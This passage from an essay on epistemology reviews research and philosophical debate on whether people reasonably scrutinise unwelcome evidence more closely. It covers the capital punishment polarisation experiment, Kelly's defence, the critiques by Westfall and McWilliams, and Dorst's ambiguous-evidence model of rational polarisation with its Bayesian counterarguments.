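Ballarini and Sloman also tried a remedy, showing half of the students the competing interpretations of each set of numbers, including the correct one, and asking them to choose the best before answering. Among the more numerate students, correct answers rose from 43% to 68%, and the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers shrank from 25 percentage points to 3. These students could recognise an unwelcome interpretation as the right one when they had to compare it with the others, though they often hadn't come up with it themselves. Among the less numerate students, the gap also shrank, from 26 points to 11, but correct answers fell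 from 28% to 13%.

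## Is it reasonable to examine unwelcome claims more closely?

Nobody has time to check everything, so it seems sensible to start with whatever looks wrong. People who look harder for faults in unwelcome claims may therefore be acting reasonably, even if the habit sometimes misleads them. Most of the philosophical debate about this concerns a single experiment on opinions about the death penalty.

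### The capital punishment experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied what happens when people who disagree read the same mixed evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent opinions, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time, while the other compared states that had the death penalty with neighbouring states that didn't.

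The students first saw only a study's result and rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how much it had changed their minds. They then read about its methods, critics' objections and the researchers' replies. They rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in writing, and again rated the change in their opinions. Then they did the same for the other study.

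Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, report the results of the original experiment alongside those of their own repeat. In the original, supporters of capital punishment rated the quality of the study that favoured their view at 1.5 and the other at −1.6. Opponents rated the study that favoured their view at −0.3 and the other at −2.1. Afterwards, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to capital punishment, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points more hostile. This is belief polarisation, in which two people's opinions move further apart after both see the same mixed evidence.

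When they had seen only the results, both groups said the favourable study had moved them towards capital punishment and the unfavourable one away from it. Once they had read the methods and the criticisms, supporters said that even the unfavourable study had left them 0.7 points more in favour. This suggests that scrutiny made the groups diverge. But Lord and colleagues had supplied the criticisms, so the students didn't need to find faults themselves. They could side with the critics on one study and the researchers on the other.

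### How often people polarise

Lord and colleagues asked the students how much their opinions had changed, instead of measuring the opinions before and after. The two methods can give opposite answers. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Greitemeyer, 2014), 662 students rated how strongly they thought violent video games increase or decrease aggression, on a scale from −5 to 5. They then read summaries of two invented studies, one that found an increase and one that found no effect. The 397 students who had expected an increase thought more highly of the study that found one, and the other 265 preferred the study that didn't. Both groups said they had become slightly surer of their views. But when the students used the original scale again, the groups' averages had moved closer together, from 2.42 to 2.02 in the first group and from −0.97 to −0.65 in the second.

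Some of that convergence may be an artefact of sorting people by their first answers, as Greitemeyer did. People who give an unusually high or low answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, whatever they read in between. But this effect couldn't easily hide a large shift towards more extreme answers.

Guess and Coppock's repeat, with 118 people recruited online in 2014, closely matched the original. Supporters and opponents again preferred the study that suited them and again reported moving apart. Guess and Coppock think the original experiment was flawed because it had no control condition, so it couldn't show what effect the evidence had. In the larger experiment that included their repeat, they randomly assigned people to see different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they saw. Guess and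 Coppock add that no repeat that compared people's attitudes before and after they saw the evidence has found polarisation.

Some people do polarise. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, call a shift from a moderate to a more extreme position "real but infrequent", and suggest that thinking about the issue causes it more than new evidence does. The topic and the tone may matter too. *Confronting Core Issues* used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against participants' deeply held positions, and found credible evidence of polarisation only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

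So people do judge unwelcome studies more harshly, but this seldom makes their views more extreme. They can think less of a study and still change their minds a little because of it. The best-known defence of treating welcome and unwelcome studies differently is mainly about whether doing so is reasonable, and the doubts about polarisation don't settle that question.

### Dismissing an argument and finding its fault

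In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly (2008) took polarisation to be well established and asked whether people who polarise must be unreasonable. He considered only how they respond to the evidence, not what they should do on learning that others disagree with them.

One possibility is that they are dogmatists. Suppose Ruth has good evidence that the pesticide is safe. If it is safe, then any evidence that it is harmful is misleading, and it is sensible to ignore misleading evidence. So it seems that Ruth may ignore any future evidence of harm. The philosopher Saul Kripke devised this argument, known as the dogmatism paradox. Each step looks plausible, but the conclusion would let anyone with a justified belief ignore all new evidence against it. Kelly recalls a story by the philosopher Charles Peirce, whose friend begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case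 its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. The friend reasoned that Peirce accepted free trade as the true doctrine and didn't wish to believe what wasn't true.

Gilbert Harman's solution is that new evidence can change what Ruth is justified in believing. Before she sees any evidence of harm, she is justified in expecting that such evidence would be misleading. Once she sees some, her total evidence changes and may no longer justify her belief that the pesticide is safe. In that case, she has also lost her reason for calling the new evidence misleading. If the new evidence is weak, her belief may still be justified, but only after she takes that evidence into account.

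Dogmatism also makes beliefs depend on accidents of timing. Kelly imagines someone with no opinion on a hypothesis who consults two equally reliable authorities, one who affirms it and one who denies it. A dogmatist would believe whichever they visited first, even if they chose that one because the office was nearer. Kelly assumes instead that what is reasonable to believe depends on a person's total evidence, not on the order in which they acquired it.

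But the people in the experiments don't seem to be dogmatists. A dogmatist needs to know only which side a study supports. People usually pay more attention to unwelcome evidence than to welcome evidence, as Edwards and Smith found with arguments. Kelly quotes Gilovich, who called the students' criticisms in the capital punishment experiment "largely appropriate".

Kelly explains the difference with two versions of a story about Socrates and his friend Cebes. In both, Cebes is confident that human beings don't have immortal souls, and Socrates argues that they do. In one version, Cebes reasons that the argument must have a flaw because its conclusion is false, but he doesn't look for the flaw. In the other, he also suspects a flaw, so he examines the argument more thoroughly than he otherwise would. He eventually notices that Socrates has used a word in two senses, which he would have missed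 if he had read less carefully.

Either way, Cebes would have accepted the argument if he had started out neutral, which looks suspicious. But when asked what is wrong with the argument, the dogmatic Cebes can offer only his own opinion about souls, while the other Cebes can point to the ambiguous word. Disbelief led the second Cebes to look for a flaw, but his objection doesn't depend on that disbelief and would be just as good coming from someone who believed in immortal souls. Kelly says much the same about desire. The philosopher Robert Nozick openly wanted to refute arguments that people lack knowledge or free will. His criticism was as good as anyone's if that wish led him to a real flaw, but not if it made him overrate a weak objection.

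A debunker who finds a misquoted document is like the Cebes who found the ambiguity. Calling the debunker biased doesn't answer the criticism, because anyone can check the quotation. Someone who rejects the whole theory without finding a fault looks more like the dogmatist, though Kelly allows that this can also be legitimate, as it is with Zeno's paradoxes.

However, Cebes has learned only that one argument fails. He may keep disbelieving in immortal souls if he already had good reasons to, but the ambiguity isn't a further reason. If he has spent years accepting all arguments against immortal souls without rereading any of them, this defence of his criticism doesn't show that his overall opinion is reasonable.

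### Thinking of other explanations

Unwelcome evidence also makes people look for other explanations. In Kelly's example, only one of two neighbouring states has the death penalty, and that state has fewer murders. Someone who believes the death penalty deters murder is likely to stop at that explanation, while someone who doesn't will look for another and may think of a plausible one.

According to Kelly, how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which alternatives a person is aware of. In his example, the fact that living things are well suited to their surroundings supported the hypothesis of a divine designer less strongly once Darwin had proposed another explanation, even for people who saw no reason to prefer Darwin's.

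Thinking of another explanation for a result can greatly weaken its support for a claim, even without new data. Suppose that Ruth gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that the pesticide causes headaches, and then reads that most of the campaign group's forty workers had headaches. She thinks this result had a 0.9 chance of occurring if the pesticide causes headaches but, because she can think of no other cause, only a 0.1 chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, her probability for the claim rises to 0.18/0.26, or 0.69. Then she remembers that the workers were in the fields during a heatwave. If she therefore raises the 0.1 chance to 0.6, her probability for the claim falls to 0.18/0.66, or 0.27.

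If Ruth had welcomed the result, she might never have thought of the heat. The regulator's survey may have found few workers ill because the ill ones had quit, but she hasn't thought of that explanation, since she expected the result. Kelly compares the cumulative effect to an invisible hand. People end up with few alternative explanations for evidence that fits their existing beliefs and many for evidence against them.

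### Whether the order of the evidence matters

This seems to bring back the problem with dogmatism. Suppose two people see the same two studies in opposite orders. Each forms an opinion from the first study and then looks for other ways to explain the second. They may end up disagreeing only because of the order, which Kelly has said should not affect what is reasonable.

Kelly replies that they have the same data but not the same total evidence. In this broader sense, "evidence" includes everything a person is aware of that affects what they are justified in believing, such as the explanations they have thought of. The order of the studies led them to think of different explanations. Anyone with the same data and the same explanations would be justified in believing the same thing, however they had arrived at them.

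Westfall (2024), in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, agrees with much of Kelly's defence but not with this reply. On Kelly's view, two people hardly ever have the same evidence, and thinking hard about evidence changes what evidence a person has. Westfall prefers to say that the rule that the order of evidence shouldn't affect belief applies only to ideal reasoners, who never overlook anything. People with limited time do better when they let earlier evidence guide where they look, even though the order then affects what they believe.

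In a passage that Kelly quotes, Lord and colleagues see nothing wrong with giving more credence to studies that agree with a known or strongly assumed truth. They would criticise only those students who had been surer than their original evidence warranted. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, likewise notes that people need not avoid every bias in judging research. Kelly objects that the view of Lord and colleagues permits a mild dogmatism, since the conclusions of a person who discounts whatever contradicts their current opinion will again depend on the order in which they meet the evidence.

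The objection applies to a general permission to discount unwelcome claims, but not to Bayes' rule, which gives the same final result whichever report comes first. A student with good evidence for deterrence can reasonably suspect that a study with the opposite result was badly done, just as listeners can reasonably lose trust in a source that makes an improbable claim, as long as they don't count the improbability twice.

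### Where to spend an evening

Kelly separates how much effort to give a piece of evidence from what to believe afterwards. The first is a practical question. Someone about to miss a flight has a good reason to stop reading about a pesticide, but the departure time has no bearing on whether the pesticide is safe.

On the practical question, Kelly compares individuals with scientists. Scientists spend little time seeking new explanations for what their theory already explains and a lot of time on anomalies, the observations that don't fit the theory. This seems reasonable, and he is reluctant to call the same habit unreasonable in everyone else. He admits that the accepted theories of a mature science may have a standing that one person's opinions lack. Scientists also have colleagues who suspect different things and may check assumptions that others took for granted.

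Westfall argues that nobody could sensibly examine all evidence equally. If a friend you know to be kind does something kind, it would be neurotic to spend hours considering other explanations. If the friend does something that looks cruel, you should look more closely, because what you know about them suggests the appearance is misleading.

A small calculation supports this. Suppose Ruth has ten reports from sources she trusts and ten from sources she distrusts, and time to read one report an evening for ten evenings. She thinks that 10% of the trusted reports and 60% of the distrusted ones contain a fatal fault, meaning one that makes the report worthless as evidence. If a report has such a fault, she has a 50% chance of finding it when she reads the report. She can expect to find three fatal faults if she reads only distrusted reports, 1.75 if she reads five of each kind, and 0.5 if she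 reads only trusted ones.

But suppose she is wrong about the trusted sources, and four of their ten reports contain fatal faults. If she spends every evening on the distrusted reports, she will accept all four, and nothing she reads will reveal the mistake. Finding three faults in the distrusted reports and none in the trusted ones may even seem to confirm her estimates. She could guard against this by spending two of her evenings on trusted reports chosen at random. By her own estimates, this would reduce the number of faults she expects to find from 3 to 2.5, but it would give her slightly more than a one in three chance of finding at least one of the faults she didn't expect.

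The number of faults Ruth finds is also a poor guide to how much an evening's reading improves her judgment. Suppose she accepts a report if she thinks it is more likely sound than not, and otherwise rejects it. The table shows how one evening's reading changes the chance that she judges a report wrongly, given her own estimates.

| Ruth's estimate that the report has a fatal fault | Chance that an evening finds it | Chance of a wrong verdict without the evening | Chance of a wrong verdict with it |
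|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 60% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 80% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

A report that she thinks is 60% likely to be faulty is worth an evening of checking, because she will accept it if she finds nothing. At 80%, an evening is more likely to turn up a fault but can't change her verdict, because she will still think the report is probably faulty if she finds nothing. It would take three evenings without finding a fault for her to accept it. If she wants to avoid mistakes and can give each report only one evening, she would do better to check a report she trusts than one from a source she despises. A debunker may still have reason to check the despised source, since other people believe it and a fault might change their minds.

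The essay *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* criticises Kelly on related grounds. It distinguishes virtuous scrutiny, which has a real chance of lowering a person's confidence in what they already believe, from vicious scrutiny, which has no real chance of doing so. As soon as they hear which side a study supports, people who scrutinise viciously can predict that they will reject it, just as a dogmatist can. This is a fair criticism of someone who would never change their mind however long they looked. But even a critic who can't be persuaded may find a real fault, and Kelly's point about Cebes would still apply to that fault.

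### Lowering confidence

Kelly thinks people who learn that their scrutiny has been selective should take this into account when deciding what to believe. He imagines someone who knows a man called Leopold only through an acquaintance they have no reason to distrust. The acquaintance reports everything discreditable about Leopold and leaves out the rest. The listener can reasonably think badly of Leopold at first, but should think less badly of him after learning that the reports were selective.

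People who examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence do something similar to themselves, and end up with evidence skewed towards what they already believed. Kelly thinks that those who don't know this can still be reasonable, though he is less sure than in Leopold's case, because here people cause the bias themselves. Those who do know should be less confident in the beliefs that selective scrutiny is likely to have favoured. Kelly applies this to opinions that people pick up early, perhaps from their parents, and later acquire better reasons for. They might not have such favourable reasons if they hadn't held the opinion for so long, which is a problem for the reply that only their current reasons matter.

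This is a large concession in a defence of selective scrutiny, and it applies to anyone who has read this far. Ruth may remain as confident as before in her three criticisms of the campaign group's report, but she should be less sure that the regulator's report is sound, and therefore less sure that the pesticide is safe.

Kelly doesn't say how much less sure Ruth should be. To work that out, she would have to estimate what she would have found by reading the regulator's report as closely as the other one, and it might be easier just to read it that closely. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) traces several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, and proposes getting people to consider them. Ruth could ask what she would have said about the regulator's survey if it had found that the pesticide was harmful.

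Westfall rejects the concession. In Westfall's view, people in polarised debates about vaccines and climate change who have good reasons to find the other side's claims implausible should go on examining those claims more critically, and knowing that they do this should not make them less confident. Any reason to lower their confidence would come from more general puzzles, such as how to respond to disagreement. The philosopher Kevin Dorst also disagrees with Kelly, and thinks that selective scrutiny can be rational even for people who foresee where it will lead them.

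Westfall's examples are persuasive partly because other people have done the checking. Hostile critics have examined the evidence on vaccines for decades, so someone who has never looked for faults in it can be fairly confident that others have. The concession matters more for a belief that only friendly readers have examined. Westfall's defence also requires the initial judgments of plausibility to be justified. Past selective scrutiny may have helped to produce those judgments, so a person can't easily use them to show that the scrutiny did no harm.

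A believer in a conspiracy theory could defend themselves in the same way. Westfall discusses QAnon, whose followers believe that a cabal of satanic paedophiles conspired against Donald Trump. Westfall grants that someone could in principle come to such beliefs reasonably, for instance if they grew up in an isolated cult. But most followers would need a good reason to trust an anonymous forum poster who made extraordinary claims, and Westfall doubts they have one.

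### Faults that a person could have noticed

The philosopher Emily McWilliams thinks Kelly is too lenient even to people who don't know about their bias. Kelly counts the faults a person has found as part of their evidence, but not the ones they missed. As Westfall explains the criticism, McWilliams would also count "motivated defeaters". A defeater is something that undermines a person's reason for a belief. It is motivated if the person would have grasped it by reflecting further on evidence they already have, but had no motive to do so. On this view, if the evidence for a welcome claim contains such a fault, it doesn't justify more confidence in the claim, even if the person hasn't noticed the fault.

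Otherwise, McWilliams argues, people could become very confident by repeatedly reading bad evidence superficially. The view also explains a difference between speakers and listeners. If Ruth tells a friend that the regulator's survey shows that the pesticide is safe, the friend may be justified in believing it even though Ruth isn't, because only Ruth could have noticed the fault.

Westfall accepts that such faults exist but denies that they always count against the person who missed them. People could find almost any flaw in their evidence with enough reflection, so if every missed flaw counted, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything on imperfect evidence. Westfall instead proposes a minimum level of care. Bad evidence justifies nothing for people who fall below it, but those who meet it may examine some claims more closely than others. Two examples from the philosopher Errol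 Lord suggest where the line might fall. In one, a man reading a magazine doesn't take in his wife's remark that she can't collect their son that day. In the other, the same man has a slip of paper in a book on his shelf that records what he ate on a date years ago. He was in a position to know what his wife had told him, but not what was on the slip. Westfall admits having no principled way to draw the line between such cases.

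McWilliams takes a different approach in the handbook chapter *Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism*. Evidentialism is the view that whether a belief is justified depends only on the evidence the person has at the time. McWilliams accepts that evidentialism doesn't condemn beliefs that people protect by gathering and judging evidence in a biased way. Most people would call these beliefs unjustified, which McWilliams takes as a reason to doubt that evidentialism is a complete account of justification. Critics of Kelly can therefore argue either that the faults a person missed are part of their evidence, or that justification depends on something besides evidence, such as how well the person inquired.

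Ruth's case fits the idea of poor inquiry better. She couldn't have learned that the survey lacked a comparison group by reflecting on the regulator's summary, because that information was on the methods page. Simion argues in *Resistance to Evidence* that people have a duty to form and revise their beliefs in response to available evidence, and that resisting evidence within easy reach is a kind of malfunction. The methods page was within easy reach, since Ruth was holding the report. But missing a fault that only a statistician with the original data could find needn't make her belief unreasonable.

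## What a failed search for faults shows

Suppose Ruth resolves to do better. When the regulator publishes a report on another pesticide, she spends an evening reading it, including the methods page, and finds nothing wrong. Either the report has no serious fault or she missed one. How much this should reassure her depends on how likely a fault was to begin with and how good she is at finding one.

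### The standard calculation

Let *f* be the probability, before she starts, that the report has a serious fault, and let *d* be her detection rate. She can come away with nothing because there is a fault and she misses it, which has probability f(1−d), or because there is no fault, which has probability 1−f. After a fruitless search, the probability that the report has a fault is therefore:

f(1−d) / [f(1−d) + (1−f)]

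With *f* = 0.5, a careful reader whose detection rate is 0.8 should end up at 0.17, and a careless one with a rate of 0.2 should end up at 0.44. So finding nothing counts in the report's favour, and it counts for more the better the search was. Only someone with no chance of finding a fault learns nothing by looking. (The formula assumes that readers never imagine faults that aren't there.)

How likely Ruth is to spot a fault depends on what kind it is, so her evening of searching may provide good evidence about the study's design and almost none about whether anyone invented the data. Rereading the report won't help much, because she will still miss any fault she missed the first time for lack of statistics. A second reader with different training would help more.

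### Why nobody can plan to be persuaded

Before the careful reader opens the report, her probability that it contains a fault is 0.5. She has a 40% chance of finding one, which would raise that probability to 1, and a 60% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to about 0.17. The average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.17, or 0.5, the probability she started with.

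This holds for any values of *f* and *d*. The denominator of the formula is the probability of finding nothing, so multiplying by that probability cancels it out and leaves *f*(1−*d*). Adding the probability of finding a fault, *fd*, gives *f* again. In general, an ideal Bayesian's present probability equals the average of the probabilities she might have later, a rule called conservation of expected evidence, Reflection or the martingale property. She can still be fairly sure which way her probability will move. The careless reader has a 90% chance of finding nothing, which lowers the probability of a fault slightly, from 0.5 to 0.44, but this is balanced by a 10% chance of finding a fault, which raises it to 1.

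The rule makes it hard to rig one's own inquiries. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow considers someone who wants to doubt evolution and so chooses a creationist book over a biology textbook. This reader expects the book to contain facts that are awkward for evolution, and should already have allowed for them. The book should increase the reader's doubts only if the facts are more awkward than expected, and should reduce those doubts if the facts are less awkward. Similarly, a juror who has heard only the prosecution should keep an open mind if its case was about as strong as one-sided cases usually are.

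The same goes for a debunker who opens a despised report expecting to find five faults. Finding five shouldn't change the debunker's opinion of the report, and finding only two should improve it. Salow excludes people who exploit their own bad reasoning, for example by printing unwelcome arguments in Comic Sans, and people who expect to forget relevant information.

### Opinions that people can see coming

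Real people do seem to foresee how their opinions will change. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) gives the example of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford. Cohen had no view on whether a certain philosophical distinction was legitimate, but most students at Oxford accepted it and most at Harvard didn't. Once he had chosen Oxford, he could predict that he would come to accept the distinction, even though his choice was no evidence for or against it. Similarly, most people can guess that spending an hour searching the internet for a puzzling symptom would leave them more worried.

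In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Dorst describes a case where the direction of the change is less obvious. Nathan is 50% confident that abortion is wrong and 50% confident that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between the two claims, so he is also 50% confident that they are either both true or both false. He is about to get involved in American politics, where nearly everyone accepts both claims or rejects both. If he thinks there is at least an 80% chance that he will become at least 70% confident that the claims are both true or both false, his expected future confidence in this is at least 56%, which is higher than his current 50%.

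A commenter objected that Nathan might change his mind because he learns the parties' positions, which would be ordinary evidence. Dorst replied that anyone about to become political already knows them. Nathan might also suspect from the start that whichever party is right about abortion is right about guns, and Dorst has a more general proof that covers this case. These arguments make it plausible that people's opinions break the rule, but they don't show that breaking it is reasonable. The usual conclusion would be that Nathan is about to be irrational.

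### The word puzzle

Dorst thinks Nathan may be perfectly rational, and uses a puzzle to explain why. A player sees a string of letters and blanks and has seven seconds to decide whether an English word fits. PLANET fits P_A_ET, but nothing fits P_G_ER. A player who finds a word knows exactly what to believe, but one who doesn't will wonder whether they are missing something obvious, and won't be sure how far their confidence ought to fall. Dorst calls evidence "ambiguous" when it is rational to be unsure what it is rational to think. In MIT News' *How do reasonable people disagree?*, he says much the same about looking for faults in a study. Finding one gives clear evidence against the study, but failing to find one can leave people not knowing "what to make of it".

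In the main example, Haley knows that a fair coin decides whether any word fits the string she gets. When there is a word, she has an even chance of finding it. With *f* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.5, the formula gives 1/3 as the probability she should assign to there being a word if she finds none. She will be certain that there is a word a quarter of the time and at 1/3 the rest of the time, which averages 0.5, as the rule requires.

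Dorst objects that this ignores hints. A string can look as if a word fits even when the player can't name the word. In his model, if Haley misses a word, the string is "word-like" and the rational response is to be 2/3 confident that there is a word. If there is no word, the rational response is to be 1/3 confident. But she can't be certain whether the string is word-like, so she can't be certain which response is rational. Before she sees the string, she can expect her confidence to rise from 0.5 to an average of ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3, or about 0.58.

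Despite this apparent defect, Haley moves towards the truth in each of the three cases, and she moves further when there is a word. Dorst counts a change of belief as rational only if the person can expect beforehand that it will leave them at least as accurate on every question and lead to decisions at least as good. By this standard, Haley should be willing to let her later self make any decision for her. Dorst proves that if people could always be certain what the rational response was, this condition would be equivalent to conservation of expected evidence. If they can't, a change of belief can meet the condition even when the person expected its direction.

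### A study that may have a fault

Dorst applies the same model to a reader who examines a study supporting the claim that guns increase safety. The reader is 25% confident of the claim and thinks the study is as likely to be faulty as sound. The claim has a probability of 20% if the study is faulty and 30% if it is sound. If there is a fault, the reader has an even chance of finding it.

| What happens | Chance | New belief, standard model | New belief, Dorst's model |
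|---|---|---|---|
| The reader finds a fault | 25% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| There is a fault, but the reader misses it | 25% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| There is no fault | 50% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.242 |

On the standard model, every failed search has the same effect, because the reader learns only that they found nothing. On Dorst's model, a reader who misses a fault has some inkling that it is there and should stay suspicious. That lowers the average to 0.242, so the reader can expect looking for faults to make them slightly less confident of the claim. Someone who examined a study on the other side would expect to become more confident of the claim.

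The expected change is less than one percentage point. A failed search still favours the study in Dorst's model. Averaged over all failed searches, belief in the claim rises from 0.25 to about 0.256, compared with 0.267 in the standard model. With these numbers, finding nothing should reassure the reader about a third as much in Dorst's model as in the standard one.

### From small steps to a long drift

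Small expected changes can add up. Suppose Haley plays a hundred rounds, fifty of the coins land heads, and she finds 25 words. Her probabilities for the separate coins add up to 50 heads on the standard model and about 58 on Dorst's. On Dorst's model, if she treats the coins as independent, her confidence that more than half landed heads rises from 46% before the first round to about 97%, although exactly half did.

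She could have predicted this, and at the start she wouldn't have wanted her later self to make her decisions about the total. Dorst proves that steps which fully meet his condition can't add up to such a drift, so he relaxes it. Each step now only has to be expected to improve accuracy on the question the person cares about, which for Haley is how the searches went and how the coins landed. He also has her forget each string once she has played it. She can then no longer wonder whether it looked word-like, so she keeps the confidence she had and treats it as settled. At every stage she expects the next round to make her more accurate and the rounds after it to make her less so. But once she has played the next round and forgotten its string, the one after that looks worthwhile too.

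Haley may be able to avoid this result. She found 25 words in a hundred rounds, which is what she should expect if fifty coins landed heads. Dorst replies that she doesn't know which coins she is too confident about. To conclude that the coins she came to doubt had landed tails, she would have to assume that she had responded rationally, and she can't be sure of that. This reply is fair if she is trying to correct her opinion of each coin. It is less convincing about the total number of heads, which she could estimate from the number of words she found and her detection rate.

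Another player, Thomas, gets a string with a word when the coin lands tails, so his opinion drifts the other way. Haley and Thomas could narrow their disagreement by telling each other which words they found, but after enough rounds neither will remember most of them. Dorst thinks something like this happened to him and his old friend Dan, who stayed in a conservative town while Dorst went to a liberal university. The two friends often agree about what a particular shooting or act of self-defence shows, but still disagree about whether guns make people safer.

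### What Dorst simulated and what he measured

For people to diverge like this over real studies, they must choose to examine different ones. Dorst simulated two groups who started 50% confident of a claim. One group was better at finding faults in studies against the claim, and the other in studies for it. Each person repeatedly chose which of two studies to examine, picking the one they expected to improve their accuracy more. With 100 simulated people in each group, average confidence ended at 60% in the first group and 39% in the second.

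So, under Dorst's assumptions, people who care only about accuracy could scrutinise studies selectively and come to disagree more. He assumed that the groups differed in their detection rates, that everyone knew their own rate for each study, and that failed searches were ambiguous in his sense. He cites research on belief bias, among other work, to support the difference in detection rates, but researchers still dispute whether people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve or are only more willing to reject them.

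A further simulation shows that the effect of scrutiny depends on how reliably people detect faults. Dorst gave everyone arguments for the same claim. Among people who never scrutinised the arguments, average confidence in the claim rose from 0.5 to 0.65. It stayed at 0.50 among those who scrutinised every argument and found a fault whenever there was one. When they sometimes missed faults, it ended at 0.55 or 0.46, depending on how ambiguous Dorst had made their failed searches.

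Dorst also recruited 250 people online to test the word puzzle, and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant received evidence about four coin tosses. Some saw letter strings. For half of this group, a word fitted the string if the coin landed heads, and for the other half, a word fitted if it landed tails. Afterwards, the first half were on average 57.7% confident of heads, and the second half 36.3%. The remaining participants saw a marble drawn from an urn. The urn held one black marble and one of another colour if the coin had landed one way, and no black marbles if it had landed the other way. A black marble settles the matter, as finding a word does, and any other marble is weak evidence, but participants don't have to wonder whether they have missed something. Here the averages were 54.6% and 48.1%. The gap was about 15 points larger with the letter strings, with a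 95% interval from 7 to 23.

So people's opinions did diverge, more with word puzzles than with marbles. Whether they did so for Dorst's reason is less clear. Suppose that players find half of the words but believe they find only a fifth. After a failed search, the formula will put their confidence that there is a word at 0.44 when it should be 0.33, and their average confidence will be 0.58, the same as Haley's. The cause would be their mistake about their detection rate, not ambiguous evidence. The marble results don't rule this out, because Dorst told those participants what was in the urn.

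The distinctive part of the model is the hint. If Haley misses a word, she should be 67% confident that there is one, compared with 33% if there is none. Among participants who said they hadn't found a word, average confidence was 42% when there was one and 39% when there wasn't, not a reliable difference. Many people who reported finding a word were less than certain of it, so Dorst tried counting everyone who was less than 100% confident as not having found one. The figures became 52% and 45%, a reliable difference. But he hadn't planned this analysis, and the new group may include people who had found the word and were only a little unsure, which would raise the 52% figure.

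Dorst points out that the experiment showed only that he could predict participants' drift, not that they could predict it themselves. It also didn't involve anyone looking for a fault in a study.

### The orthodox reply

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, another LessWrong post, defends the standard view. It argues that Dorst never makes clear what Haley observes. If a string is word-like exactly when a word fits, then being word-like is the same as having a word, and calling it a hint adds nothing. If Haley gets some impression of the string, that impression is an observation, however subjective, and she can estimate beforehand how often she would get it with and without a word. She can then update on it in the ordinary way, and the predictable drift disappears.

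For example, suppose that when Haley finds no word, the string looks promising to her 2/3 of the time if it contains a word and 1/3 of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, she should be 50% confident that there is a word if the string looks promising and 20% confident if it doesn't. These outcomes have probabilities of 1/3 and 5/12. The remaining quarter of the time, she finds a word and is 100% confident. Her average confidence is again 50%, even though she has made full use of the hint.

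Dorst replies that this assumes Haley can always tell which impression she has had. She may be sensitive to whether a string is word-like without knowing that she is, just as people can be humble without being sure of it. His model depends on this uncertainty, because if Haley knew for certain that 2/3 was the rational response, she could infer that there was a word.

*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that treating one's own reasoning like any other instrument can't coherently accommodate rational uncertainty about what rationality requires, and suggests that the cases which seem to involve such uncertainty may not. For example, Haley could treat her word-finding like a smoke alarm that she hasn't tested. If she thinks her detection rate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2 and she finds nothing, her probability that there is a word should fall from 1/2 to 1/3, and her probability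 that she is a poor searcher should rise from 50% to 60%. This update seems to capture the thought "maybe I'm missing something", and it produces no drift.

Salow accepts that people could rig their inquiries if they couldn't always tell what their evidence is, but takes this as a reason to think that they always can. Dorst, who credits Salow as an inspiration, argues in the opposite direction that people's opinions do drift predictably, so if people are rational, their evidence must sometimes be ambiguous. Because this conclusion depends on people being rational, the argument can't establish that they are. Ordinary Bayesians can also move further apart after seeing the same evidence, as long as they couldn't have predicted which way their opinions would move. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) lists Dorst's paper among attempts to go beyond this standard framework or to define polarisation differently.

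### Betting against Haley

A comment under the critical post proposes a way to make a guaranteed profit from the drift. Suppose someone pays Haley 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. After her search, they buy another from her that pays $1 if it landed tails. If Haley will be 58% confident of heads on average, the second contract should cost about 42 cents. One of the two contracts must pay, so the buyer gets $1 for about 92 cents.

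But 42 cents is only her average price. She will charge nothing if she has found a word, 33 cents if she has missed one, and 67 cents if there is none, so the buyer will pay 50 cents, 83 cents or $1.17 in all. The buyer's profit isn't guaranteed, and Dorst's proof rules out only guaranteed losses on bets whose terms don't change with her confidence. Still, anyone who traded with her repeatedly at her own prices would make about 8 cents a round on average.

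A reply to the comment raises the question of how Haley could justify refusing to sell the second contract in advance for its expected later price. She can say that tails has an even chance, so the contract is worth 50 cents to her now. But then she has to admit that she expects her later valuation to be too low on average, yet closer to the truth than 50 cents in every case. Both are true in Dorst's model. Perhaps the hardest question for the theory is whether a rational person could know this about herself and not correct for it.

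Part of the dispute is about the word "rational". In an online discussion, Dorst says that it is standard to define it as "doing the best you CAN, to get to the truth", and that imperfect performance can therefore be rational when time and memory are limited. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* agrees that nobody can track every possible piece of evidence and that the resulting shortcuts may cause predictable drift, but it calls the drift a sign that someone's rationality is falling short.

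Dorst defends selective scrutiny, but he grants that someone choosing a policy for their whole life would expect to be more accurate without it. So even on his theory, Ruth has a reason to adopt a rule now, before the next report arrives and scrutinising her usual targets seems the best use of her evening.

### One odd detail

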